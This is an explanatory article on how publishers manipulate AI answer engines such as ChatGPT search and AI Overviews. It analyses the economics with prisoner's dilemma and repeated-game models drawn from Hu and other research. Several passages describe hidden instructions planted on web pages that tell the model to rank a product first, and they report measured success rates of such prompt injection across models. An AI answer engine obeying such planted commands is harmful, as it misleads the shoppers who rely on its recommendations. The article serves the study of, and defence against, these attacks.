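# Collective degradation when many publishers manipulate AI search and answer engines

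## How answer engines choose sources and why publishers try to influence them

An answer engine retrieves web pages and uses a language model to write an answer from them, usually with citations. The best-known examples are ChatGPT search, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. While a conventional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the user to read through, an answer engine returns a few paragraphs, with its sources shown as small links beside the text or not shown at all.

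A publisher here is anyone who controls a page that an answer engine may read, such as a shop, a news site or a content farm. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing pages so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend them more often. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues coined the term in *GEO* (2023), which also reported the first experiment with it. GEO usually makes sense for an individual publisher, but it is much less clear that it makes sense for publishers as a group, or for the people who ask the questions, once many publishers do it.

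### From the question to the click

Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), including the shopping question "What is the best star lamp projector for a small room?"

An answer engine first determines whether to search the web. ChatGPT can answer from what its model learned in training, and it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Google shows an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, for only some queries. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5% of queries drawn from real users but only 17.4% of bare product keywords such as "star lamp projector galaxy". Questions trigger summaries far more often than keywords do. A publisher can't control how shoppers phrase their queries, but it can try to get its brand into the model's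 training data beforehand. According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, product selection depends partly on what the model generates before it receives any new search results.

If the engine searches, it rarely uses the shopper's own words and instead writes several new queries at a time, which Google calls query fan-out. The projector question might become "quiet star projector bedroom" and "star projector throw distance". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*, collects industry counts of this step. Across 5 million such queries from April 2026, ChatGPT issued 2.1 per prompt and Grok 6.8. In 21 of 27 ChatGPT conversations that one consultant examined, the first query named a brand the user had never typed. Brands named that way appeared in the answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the retrieved pages. The sample is tiny, and a well-known brand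 would probably do better at both steps anyway, but the result suggests that the choice of brands is partly settled before the engine retrieves any pages. Some publishers respond by producing a separate page for every query the engine might write. Google's guide for website owners treats this practice as spam when its main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers.

The next step is retrieval, in which the engine pulls candidate pages from an index. Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and that the site has not opted out of AI features. OpenAI asks sites to let its search crawler in. Publishers can also work on titles, headings, summaries and machine-readable markup, though it is disputed how much this helps. In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a complete test engine over 171,003 web pages and found that such structural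 information drives retrieval. Google, however, tells site owners that its AI features need no special markup. Both can be right, because the test engine scores each structural field separately by word matching and so gives well-filled fields a weight that Google's systems may not.

A reranker, a slower and more careful model, then scores each candidate passage against the query, and only the top few go to the language model. A change that helps a page at one stage can hurt it at another. Kim and colleagues found that rewriting only a page's body text, the usual method in GEO research, often made the page harder to find. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports that in their work such rewriting cut a page's presence among the top 20 retrieved results by about 9%, its presence in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and its final citations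 by 6%.

The language model now receives the question and the surviving pages as one stretch of text and writes the answer. Martinez concludes that a page's relevance to the question and its position in that text are the most reproducible influences on what the model uses. Because the operator's instructions and the publishers' words reach the model through the same channel, a sentence on a web page can work as a command. A hidden instruction is a command addressed to the model, not to readers, that tells it what to favour. It is a form of prompt injection, which means inserting unauthorized commands into a language model's input. Experiments from 2024 onward have shown that hidden instructions can change recommendations in commercial systems.

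Rijo reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved. For products, ChatGPT also uses prices and descriptions from merchants and data providers, and it summarizes reviews from public websites. OpenAI does not verify those reviews and ratings, which gives publishers a reason to target other people's sites as well as their own.

Last, the shopper may click a link, but more often does not. Publishers used to see little of this. *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's tool for site owners now breaks out clicks and click-through rates from both features. This data is equally useful to honest publishers and to those who want to learn by trial and error which tricks work.

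### Where optimization becomes manipulation

Rewriting is GEO that changes a page's visible wording, structure or claims without addressing the model. Aggarwal and colleagues defined nine methods of rewriting, including a more authoritative tone, simpler language, and added statistics, quotations and references. For example, a shop might measure how wide a picture its projector throws from two metres away and move the figure to the page's first paragraph, which also helps the shopper.

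The shop could also add that "sleep researchers rate it the quietest model on sale" when no researcher ever did. This would still count as the technique of adding evidence to a page. Martinez points out that the founding experiment did not strictly require the statistics and references it added to be true, so its results cannot show how much of the reward was for real evidence and how much was for text that only looked like evidence. In the most extreme case, the shop could insert an instruction, hidden from people viewing the page in a browser, for any language model to rank this projector first.

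Martinez proposes four tests for drawing the boundary, and a change has to pass all of them to count as legitimate:

- Semantic preservation: the facts and their qualifications remain true after the change.
- Evidentiary authenticity: someone can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- Separation of content from instruction: the page informs its readers and issues no hidden commands to the model.
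- Disclosure and fairness: the page reveals its commercial intent and does not invent faults in competitors.

The measured picture width passes all four tests. The imaginary sleep researchers fail the authenticity test, and the hidden line fails the separation test however good the projector is. Some tests are easier to apply than others, since an engine can look for hidden commands on the page but needs outside sources to check a claimed rating. The tests also cover only one page at a time. A rewrite that passes all four can still take attention from a competitor with a better product, and a hundred shops can pass all four while spending a good deal of money on rewrites that cancel one another out.

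### Visibility share

Researchers measure a source's gains by its visibility share, the part of an answer attributed to it. The simplest version counts the words in the sentences that cite the source; when a sentence cites two sources, each gets half. Aggarwal and colleagues added the position-adjusted word count, reasoning that people read the top of an answer more than the bottom. It multiplies the number of words in each sentence by exp(−p/N), where p is the sentence's place in the answer and N is the number of sentences. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) divides by N − 1 instead, which changes the numbers slightly. With either count, researchers rescale the results so that the shares of all sources add up to 100%.

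Suppose the projector answer has five sentences and 100 words. The first sentence has 30 words and cites source A. The second has 20 and cites both A and B. The third and fourth have 20 each and cite C and D, respectively. The fifth has 10 and cites E. The position weights fall from 0.82 for the first sentence to 0.37 for the last. E's publisher then rewrites its page, and the engine cites E for the first sentence and A for the last, with everything else unchanged.

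| Source | Share by words | Position-adjusted share | Position-adjusted share after E's rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50.7% | 16.9% |
| B | 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| C | 20% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| D | 20% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| E | 10% | 6.0% | 39.9% |

E's gain of about 34 points matches A's loss because the total is fixed. The fixed total is partly an artefact of the measure, but it also reflects real scarcity, since the engine passes along a limited number of pages and answers are short. The median AI summary in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) was 67 words long.

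A method's adoption rate is the fraction of competing pages that use it. With five sources, the average share is 20% whether the adoption rate is zero, one in five, or 100%. A large gain for a lone adopter in an experiment therefore doesn't show how much any page would gain if all five used the method, though the average gain must then be zero.

A larger share also does not necessarily mean more readers. The exponential weight is an assumption about attention, and Martinez notes that the original paper had no user study to support it.

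### What a citation is worth

Answer engines have a very large audience. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, from June 2026, reports over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over a billion for AI Mode, its conversational search. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September, according to an OpenAI figure cited in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, though not all of them use it to search. AI Mode still made up only 6.8% of Google searches in October, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported in Goodwin's (2026) *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

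Meanwhile, ordinary clicks are declining. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. This comparison can mislead because the two groups of searches differ. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of one- or two-word searches, and people who type a site's name are likely to click a result anyway.

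In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) gave 1,065 people in the United States a browser extension that removed AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group. On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 averaged by people who did not. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% in an August 2026 summary. The participants were desktop users recruited through a survey platform, so the exact figure may not apply to phones, but the random assignment makes it hard to doubt that the overviews reduced clicks.

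The loss for any one site may be much smaller or much larger. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions, whose readers mostly did not yet have AI Overviews, and estimated that search visits to the English articles fell by about 5%. That figure averages over all searches, including the many that produced no overview and those by readers outside the United States. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites two individual cases, neither with a control: the music site Stereogum, which blamed AI Overviews for a 70% drop in its advertising revenue, and a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell 90%.

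Google disputes the pessimistic interpretation, saying that people are more satisfied with search and search more often. But Agarwal and Sen found no change in how often people searched and no measurable difference in how they rated the results.

Citations inside the summary mostly do not make up for the lost clicks. Pew's users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with a summary, and in the experiment such citations produced about 8% of all clicks. A news site that depends on advertising therefore gets little from being cited. The projector shop can benefit without a click, since a shopper who reads its brand name in the answer may buy the product elsewhere.

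It is also uncertain whether GEO earns back its cost. Martinez describes a website whose visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold around the time it optimized some of its pages, while visits to the pages it left alone grew 3.5-fold because ChatGPT itself was growing. A statistical comparison found an extra factor of 1.82 for the optimized pages, but a placebo check could not rule out chance. Publishers know GEO's price better than its value, and they buy it partly because their old source of visitors is shrinking.

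### The publishers' dilemma

A small game with invented numbers shows how sensible individual choices can add up to a bad result. Two shops, North and South, share business from answer engines worth 20 a week. Manipulating its pages costs a shop 2 a week. If only one shop does it, that shop takes 6 a week in business from the other. If both do it, the effects cancel and each keeps 10 before costs. Each cell in the table gives North's return first, then South's.

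| | South leaves its pages alone | South manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| North leaves its pages alone | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| North manipulates | 14, 4 | 8, 8 |

If South leaves its pages alone, North earns 14 by manipulating and 10 by abstaining. If South manipulates, North earns 8 by manipulating and 4 by abstaining. North earns more by manipulating either way, and so does South, so both manipulate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all do worse when all defect. Mutual manipulation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither shop gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Mutual abstention isn't one, because either shop could earn 14 by starting to manipulate.

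Competition for custom is zero-sum, since every cell contains 20 units and one shop's gain is the other's loss. The game as a whole is negative-sum because manipulation uses up resources. Joint returns fall from 20 to 18 when one shop manipulates and to 16 when both do. They fall further if shoppers notice that the recommendations have become worse and some stop asking for them. If total custom falls to 16 units when both shops manipulate, each is left with 6 after the resources it uses on manipulation. A shop that stopped alone would get only 4, so neither stops.

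Whether publishers face a prisoner's dilemma is an empirical question that depends on what the methods cost, how much custom they move, and how they affect the answers. If manipulation moved less than 2 of custom, it would not be worth doing. Some publishers may be in this position without knowing it, since the evidence on returns is thin. If both shops instead make the honest change, adding real measurements that make answers more useful, total custom might grow from 20 to 26. Each shop would then net 11, more than the 10 it started with, and there would be no dilemma.

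### Three kinds of loss

"Worse for everyone" can refer to three separate losses.

Publishers can waste effort, as in the table, where joint returns drop from 20 to 16. This can happen even when the shopper gets good advice.

Users can get worse answers even when only one publisher manipulates the engine and wastes little effort doing it. A single hidden instruction, which takes almost no effort to write, may be enough to lead a shopper to buy the wrong projector.

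Over time, the quality of available pages can fall. Sites that buy and test projectors may cut back when visits no longer pay for the testing, while pages written mainly to be picked up by engines multiply. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that falling traffic could set off a negative feedback loop in the supply of content. But summaries would take clicks from pages even if every publisher were honest, so a decline in original content would not by itself show that GEO was to blame.

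Degradation means that publishers' combined returns or users' answers are worse than they would be if no publisher manipulated the engines. Collapse is the stronger claim that degradation causes further degradation until the answers are no longer worth using. Degradation would most likely lead to collapse by leaving a poorer stock of pages, because engines have to draw later answers from the pages that remain. Visibility shares alone cannot reveal either condition, because they add up to 100% whether the sources are excellent or worthless.

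## Theory: manipulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma

North and South, the shops in the table above, face each other only once. Real publishers compete over the same questions repeatedly, so a shop that manipulates its pages today may provoke its rival into doing the same for years. If the expected loss from that retaliation outweighs the immediate gain, both shops can rationally choose not to manipulate, even if they don't trust each other and nobody enforces an agreement.

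That depends on how much the shops care about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value today of one unit of next week's income. Suppose each shop follows a grim trigger strategy, in which it leaves its pages alone until the other shop manipulates, and then manipulates for ever. With the earlier numbers, the shop that manipulates first earns 14 instead of 10 in the first week and 8 instead of 10 in every week after that. It gains 4 at once, and its later losses of 2 a week are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Manipulating first is therefore profitable only if δ is below two-thirds.

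*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) applies this reasoning to answer engines. Xiyang Hu of Arizona State University first posted the paper in January 2025, and it later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The main difference from the textbook game is that manipulation works only some of the time, because a language model does not always respond to the same trick in the same way. Hu calls any manipulation an attack, whether it is a hidden instruction or misleading page text.

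### The two-publisher model

Two publishers sell interchangeable products in a market worth 1 per round. In each round both decide at the same moment whether to attack, and at the end of the round each sees what the other did. Four numbers describe the situation:

- p is the probability that an attack succeeds.
- c is the cost of attacking for one round.
- β, which is less than 1, is the fraction of the market's value that remains when both attacks succeed. Hu's reasoning is that an answer containing two conflicting manipulations is a poor answer, and users trust the engine less.
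- δ is patience, as above.

If only one publisher's attack succeeds, that publisher takes the whole market. Otherwise, the two split it evenly. A publisher's expected return per round is one of four payoffs, depending on whether each publisher attacks.

| Payoff | Situation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| R | Neither attacks | 1/2 |
| T | It attacks alone | p + (1 − p)/2 − c |
| S | Only the other attacks | (1 − p)/2 |
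| Q | Both attack | βp²/2 + p(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 − c |

Q simplifies to 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c. Neither publisher has an edge when both attack, so on average each gets half the market, minus the cost of attacking and minus its share of the damage from double successes, which occur with probability p². The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > Q > S, which holds as long as c is below p/2 − (1 − β)p²/2.

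Under grim trigger, permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − δ). Attacking now and fighting for ever after is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q). Since T − R equals p/2 − c, and T − Q equals p/2 + (1 − β)p²/2, the threshold is

δ* = (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²).

Higher costs lower the threshold and so make restraint easier. A higher β raises the threshold, because mutual manipulation that does little damage is a weak deterrent. A higher p can raise or lower the threshold.

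Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual attack is an equilibrium when the two shops meet only once, and repeating it forever is still an equilibrium at every level of patience.

### Why weaker attacks can be harder to deter

Suppose δ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and an attack costs a tenth of its success probability, so c = 0.1p. At p = 0.6 the threshold is 0.48/0.816, or about 0.59. δ is just above this, so both publishers are patient enough for restraint to hold. The engine then introduces a defence that halves the success rate to 0.3. The threshold rises to 0.24/0.354, or about 0.68, so restraint fails and the publishers start attacking each other, even though the defence works as intended.

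| Success rate p | Gain in first round | Loss in each later round | Value today of later losses | Net gain from attacking | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.057 | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 0.240 | 0.168 | 0.252 | −0.012 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.360 | 0.333 | 0.500 | −0.140 | 0.52 |

The defence halves the first-round gain that tempts a publisher to attack, because that gain is proportional to p. But it cuts the later losses that punish an attack by about two-thirds, because they come partly from double successes, whose probability falls from 36% to 9%. Strong attacks help sustain cooperation here because both publishers know how damaging mutual attacks would be.

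The result holds only under rather special conditions. It applies to publishers whose δ lies between 0.59 and 0.68, because more patient publishers hold back in both cases and less patient ones attack in both. It also assumes that less successful attacks cost less. If the defence halves the success rate but an attack still costs 0.06 per round, the threshold falls to 0.51, well below that range, and these publishers still hold back.

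The defence does harm only if fear of retaliation was restraining the publishers beforehand. In that case, their joint return falls from 1 to 0.886 per round. If they were already attacking each other at p = 0.6, the defence raises their joint return from 0.664 to 0.886. If manipulation is already widespread, an engine's operator has little reason to worry that the defence will disrupt cooperation.

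A δ of 0.6 is also very low for a business if a round lasts a week. A firm that discounts its income by 10% a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998. Hu does not specify how long a round lasts, but the natural interpretation is the time a rival needs to notice an attack and respond. Two shops that check each other's pages every week would have a δ well above both thresholds. The example fits publishers that react very slowly, or that expect the engine to change so much by the next round that restraint now will not benefit them.

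### The futile defense region

An attacker may also be able to choose how strong an attack to build. Hu supposes that a defence puts a ceiling on the success rate and that attackers can pick any p up to that ceiling. With the same numbers, the total return from breaking the peace is highest at

p* = ((1 − δ)/2 − 0.1) / (δ(1 − β)) = 0.1/0.36, or about 0.28.

An attacker does best with a success rate of 0.28. At lower rates the attack wins too rarely, and at higher rates the mutual attacks that follow do too much damage. It therefore makes no difference to the attacker whether the engine's ceiling on the success rate is 0.95, 0.6 or 0.3. Hu calls this range of ceilings the futile defense region, where the engine spends money on lowering the ceiling without reducing the best return available from attacking.

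Pushing the ceiling below 0.28 shrinks that return, but in this example it stays positive until the ceiling reaches zero. Even at p = 0.1, an attack gains about 0.02 overall, because a weak attack costs very little. Raising the cost is far more effective. If attacks cost 0.2p instead of 0.1p, restraint is the better choice at every success rate. Adding a flat charge of 0.014 per round, or 1.4% of the market, to the original cost would also be enough. Hu therefore recommends penalizing attackers whether or not the attack succeeds.

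Hu's formula assumes that the rival retaliates with the same success rate that the first attacker chose, so a mild attack draws only a mild response. This is a weak point in the argument, because a real rival would presumably retaliate with the strongest attack it could build. With these numbers, each publisher would then earn most by attacking at the ceiling in every round, whatever the other does, so the level of the ceiling would matter after all. But lowering it from 0.6 to 0.3 would still make things worse, by moving the publishers from restraint to mutual attacks. The objection therefore weakens the case for the futile region more than the case for the paradox of weaker attacks.

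### Milder punishments and unequal rivals

Grim trigger is an extreme policy because one attack ends cooperation for good. Hu also analyses tit-for-tat, in which a publisher copies whatever its rival did in the previous round. If an attacker stops after one round, it suffers one round of retaliation and then cooperation resumes. Under tit-for-tat, restraint requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S), which equals 1 − 2c/p. The damage factor β drops out because the two publishers never attack in the same round.

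With c = 0.1p, this threshold is 0.8 at every success rate. Publishers with δ = 0.6 would therefore attack at both p = 0.6 and p = 0.3, so the defence would have no cooperation to disrupt. Forgiveness limits the harm from a single attack but also reduces the penalty for attacking. Hu also considers a publisher that plans one unbroken run of attacks followed by permanent restraint. With these numbers, it would stop after one round at p = 0.6 but never stop at p = 0.3, because continued mutual attacks would reduce its payoff so little.

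The threshold also depends on whether the cost c recurs. A publisher writes a hidden instruction once, and the text then stays on the page. If publishers bear c only once, the threshold becomes (p − 2c)/(p − 2c + (1 − β)p²). At p = 0.6 and c = 0.06 that is 0.69 instead of 0.59, so restraint already fails at the higher success rate. A one-time cost seems closer to how web pages work than one that recurs every round, although publishers do have to revise their tricks when engines change.

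When publishers differ, restraint depends on the one with the most to gain from attacking, which may be the one with the higher success rate, lower costs or less patience. Suppose that North's attacks succeed with probability 0.6 and South's with probability 0.3, at costs of 0.06 and 0.03. If both attack every round, North earns 0.536 per round and South earns 0.266, whereas each earns 0.5 if neither attacks. The threat of permanent retaliation therefore cannot deter North, however patient it is. Hu concludes that engines should concentrate their monitoring on the most capable attackers. Skill at GEO surely varies a good deal between a specialist agency and a small shop, so this asymmetry is probably a more serious threat to restraint than anything in the symmetric case.

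### Estimating p and c from published attacks

Hu takes rough values for p from three sets of experiments. The highest come from *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024), in which direct attacks succeeded in about 95–100% of trials in some search settings, but attacks placed on an external page succeeded at most about 25% of the time. Pfrommer and colleagues (2024) improved a normalized ranking score by between 54% and 96%, depending on the model. Tang and colleagues, including Hu, moved target products to average positions between 1.46 and 2.50 in lists of ten, and between 1.87 and 2.39 in lists of eight.

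Hu converts an average position r in a list of K items into a success rate with the formula (K − r)/(K − 1), which gives values from 0.80 to 0.95. This is generous to the attacker, because success in the model means taking the entire market. A product that always came second out of ten would score 0.89 without ever coming first.

Later results suggest much lower values for some systems. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 308 cases each and found overall success rates from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. They counted an attack as successful if the model endorsed manipulated content, which is a little different from winning a ranking. According to the summary of earlier work in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), the retrieval stage removes traditional search spam, but manipulation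 aimed at the model that writes the answer still works. So p varies with both the answer engine and the method of attack, and a value of 0.3 or less falls in the part of the worked example where a publisher gains by attacking.

Hu bases the attack cost c on the roughly $15, $50 and $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent running models from different providers. The model measures c as a fraction of one round's market value, so Hu divides these sums by a gross profit of between $1,000 and $100,000 for the relevant group of queries, which gives a range of 0.00015 to 0.45. At the low end, attacks cost almost nothing, and the threshold is 0.74 when β = 0.4 and p = 0.6. At the high end, an attack with a success rate below 0.9 is not worth making even once. Hu offers the range only as a guide for sensitivity testing, and it is too wide to show which side of the threshold real publishers are on.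 Hu does not calibrate β or δ.

### What β assumes

The model assumes that value drops when both attacks succeed. Hu justifies this assumption by citing Nestaas and colleagues' experiment, in which everyone was worse off when all parties attacked, but does not derive the drop from user behaviour or estimate its size. The results depend heavily on that size. In the worked example, restraint holds at p = 0.6 only if β is below about 0.44, so a double success has to destroy more than 55% of the market's value. If β is 0.8, the threshold is above 0.7 at both success rates, so the publishers attack with or without the defence. If β is 1 and costs are proportional to p, the threshold is 0.8 at every success rate and the paradox disappears.

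A low β makes restraint easier, so, strangely, an engine would deter publishers better if it served terrible answers whenever several of them manipulated it. Hu mentions this possibility, along with a more sensible version in which the engine demotes or removes the pages involved. That lowers the attackers' return from mutual attack without giving users bad answers.

The model hardly represents users. It treats the two products as perfect substitutes, so a shopper loses nothing when one attack succeeds, and damage occurs only when both succeed. This leaves out the harm that a single hidden instruction can do to a shopper. The degradation Hu derives is therefore a fall in publishers' joint returns, and answer quality matters only as a reason for that fall. The market also returns to its full value of 1 at the start of every round, however long the attacks have lasted, so the model can produce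 permanent degradation but not collapse.

### Whether rivals can see an attack

Grim trigger works only if publishers find out that someone has attacked. Hu assumes that they always do, but acknowledges that real publishers mostly see public signals such as rankings, citations and referral traffic. A shop may drop out of an answer because of a hidden instruction, a better page or a model update.

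Hu replies that perfect monitoring is the best case for cooperation, so if restraint fails even when everyone sees every attack, noisy signals can only make matters worse. This is a good defence of the model's pessimistic results, but not of the cases in which restraint holds, and the paradox of weaker attacks starts from one of those cases. At p = 0.6 in the example, the later losses exceed the first gain only narrowly, by 0.252 to 0.240. If the rival overlooked an ongoing attack in more than about one round in twenty, attacking would be the better choice.

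Two shops may be able to monitor each other this well, since each can read the other's public pages. *GEO-Bench* (2026), a test of methods for manipulating rankings, found that a language model acting as judge could distinguish clean text from text manipulated by any method that had a meaningful effect, although filtering out the manipulation was hard. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) assigns monitoring to the engine, which has to infer whether a rewrite improved the page or only gamed the selection.

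### From two publishers to thousands

Hu extends the model to N publishers, of whom M attack. Successful attackers split the market equally, the others get nothing, and the market loses value only if all N publishers attack and all succeed. Hu concludes that once there are many attackers, adding more makes restraint easier to sustain, because each successful attacker gets a smaller share.

This conclusion is doubtful. Hu compares attacking with the return from universal restraint, but a publisher no longer has that option once many others are attacking. Its alternative is to be a bystander, and bystanders earn something only when every attack fails. With three attackers and p = 0.6, this happens 6.4% of the time. The formula for universal attack also mistakenly assigns every attacker a successful attacker's return, ignoring the chance that its own attack fails. With two publishers and the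 numbers used above, the formula gives each 0.572 per round, while the original model gives 0.332.

With the slip corrected, the threshold for a lone attacker facing permanent retaliation from everyone is

((N − 1)p − Nc) / ((N − 1)p + (1 − β)pᴺ),

which equals δ* when N is 2. Take p = 0.6 and β = 0.4 again, and let an attack cost 12% of a publisher's fair share of the market, as it did for the two shops. With ten publishers the threshold is 0.98. A lone attacker can expect more than six times its fair share, while the threatened war would cost it little beyond the expense of fighting, because all ten attacks succeed together in only 0.6% of rounds. Even if a general war always cut the market to 40% of its value, the threshold would still be 0.88. With a hundred publishers it is about 0.998, which is roughly the weekly patience of the firm that discounts its income by 10% a year.

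Larger groups do not always need more patience. Wolitzky (2022) points out in his survey of the theory, *Cooperation in Large Societies*, that with perfect monitoring the required δ can be independent of the number of players if the gain from cheating stays bounded and the punishment stays substantial. The difficulty in Hu's setting arises because the winner takes the whole prize. But people also cooperate less in larger groups when the required patience stays the same. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) ran laboratory repeated prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs chosen to keep the required patience identical for every group size. Participants cooperated 57.2% of the time in pairs and 13.2% of the time in groups of nine, even though they could continuously see how many others were cooperating and the game's effective δ was above 0.998, compared with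 a required δ of at most two-thirds. Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do, because one defector is enough to spoil cooperation and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

Poor information makes cooperation in large groups even harder. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014) argue that threats of future punishment should not be expected to sustain cooperation in large games with noisy signals. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study groups in which each player's behaviour produces a result with some random error. For a given level of patience, cooperation requires the amount of information about individual behaviour to grow in proportion to the number of players. A signal that covers each site separately would provide that growth,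 but one such as the overall quality of answers doesn't.

They also distinguish punishing the offender from punishing the whole group. Grim trigger among publishers punishes the group, since all of them attack and all suffer. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that under noise, group punishments can work only if 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large in the number of players, which rules them out for any realistic group of thousands. As an example of a large group that does cooperate, they describe the federation of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec. It monitors its members' sales and can search the premises of those who break the rules, impound their syrup, fine them and ultimately seize their farms, so it doesn't rely on the fear that one cheat will set off a price war. Independent websites have no such federation, and no publisher can fine another.

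Some sites will manipulate whatever the others do. A content farm that expects to last only a few months, for example, has no future income to protect. Wolitzky describes a result for large anonymous populations whose members meet in random pairs: if each member has even a small fixed chance of being someone who always defects, average payoffs end up close to those of universal defection, however patient the rest are. A rational player can imitate the habitual defectors, and in a large enough population the imitation makes no noticeable difference. Answer engines don't match publishers in random pairs, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly, but publishers face much the same temptation to hide among the content farms.

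Free entry weakens targeted punishment too. A publisher with a ruined reputation can register a new domain and start again. Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, call this whitewashing and find that it destabilizes strategies of reward and punishment that would otherwise survive. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, show that considerable cooperation is still possible if newcomers have to accept poor treatment until they have built up a reputation. An engine could do this by giving new sites little prominence at first, but honest new sites would then have to wait as long as spammers who had switched domains.

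## Theory: how the engine's selection rule shapes what publishers write

In Hu's model, publishers decide only whether to attack, but real publishers also decide what to write, and their best choice depends on how the engine selects its sources. Research on competitive search treats each selection rule as a different game and works out what publishers would write under it.

### Ranking by relevance

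Search engines have long followed the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977 and which puts the pages most likely to be relevant at the top. For a fixed set of pages, and under fairly simple assumptions about users, no other ordering serves users better. But publishers edit their pages after they see the rankings. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) gives the example of a page with some sections that contain information found nowhere else. If the page ranks badly for popular queries, its publisher may delete those sections to make the sections on popular topics stand out. Users can then no longer find the deleted information, even though the engine ranked every page correctly.

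In the simplest model, each publisher writes about one topic, users read only the top result, and a publisher earns the fraction of queries for which it comes first. Suppose two-thirds of shoppers ask how bright a projector is and one-third ask how noisy it is. If North and South both write about brightness, each comes first for half the brightness queries and earns a third. Switching to noise would also earn a third, so neither has a reason to switch, and the shoppers who ask about noise find nothing. If the shops split the topics, every shopper would find an answer, 1.5 times as many as in this equilibrium. Game theorists call the ratio of the best possible total to the total in the worst equilibrium the price of anarchy.

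Ben Basat and colleagues prove that with two equally skilled publishers and one topic per page, relevance ranking never does worse than 1.5, and no other rule can guarantee better. When publishers write better on some topics than on others, or when one page can cover two topics, relevance ranking is not always the best rule, and a rule that sometimes puts a less relevant page first can leave users better off overall.

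### Publishers that never settle

In *The Search for Stability*, Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023) let publishers make small edits as well as change topic. They represent each page as a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings, much as modern retrieval systems do. Each publisher has an original page it would like to keep. Its utility is its probability of ranking first, minus a penalty that grows with its published page's distance from the original.

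Suppose that North and South both have their original pages at position 0 on a line, and the ideal answer stays at position 1. The engine gives the whole prize of 1 to the page closer to the ideal answer and splits it if they tie. The model squares distance, so a page at position x reduces its publisher's payoff by 0.8x². The shops take turns and move in steps of 0.1.

| What happens | North's position | South's position | North's return | South's return |
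|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both publish their original pages | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| North edits its page | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| South outbids North | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| North outbids South | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| They outbid each other for seven more moves, until South reaches 1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.20 |
| North withdraws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| South falls back | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.99 |
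| North outbids South | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Once South reaches 1, North can't get closer. Matching South would earn it 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it does better by returning to its original page. With no rival nearby, South can fall back to 0.1, keeping the prize and saving nearly all of the cost. North then overtakes it, and the race starts again with the roles reversed.

The shops would not settle even if they took smaller steps. Whenever one shop leads, it can save money by falling back until it is only just ahead. If they tie anywhere short of 1, either can take the whole prize with a tiny edit, and if they tie at 1, both lose money. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, in which each publisher sticks to a single page. In simulations with two publishers, Madmon and colleagues found that about 99.5% of runs under this rule either stopped in the first round or, far more often, fell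 into much the same cycle.

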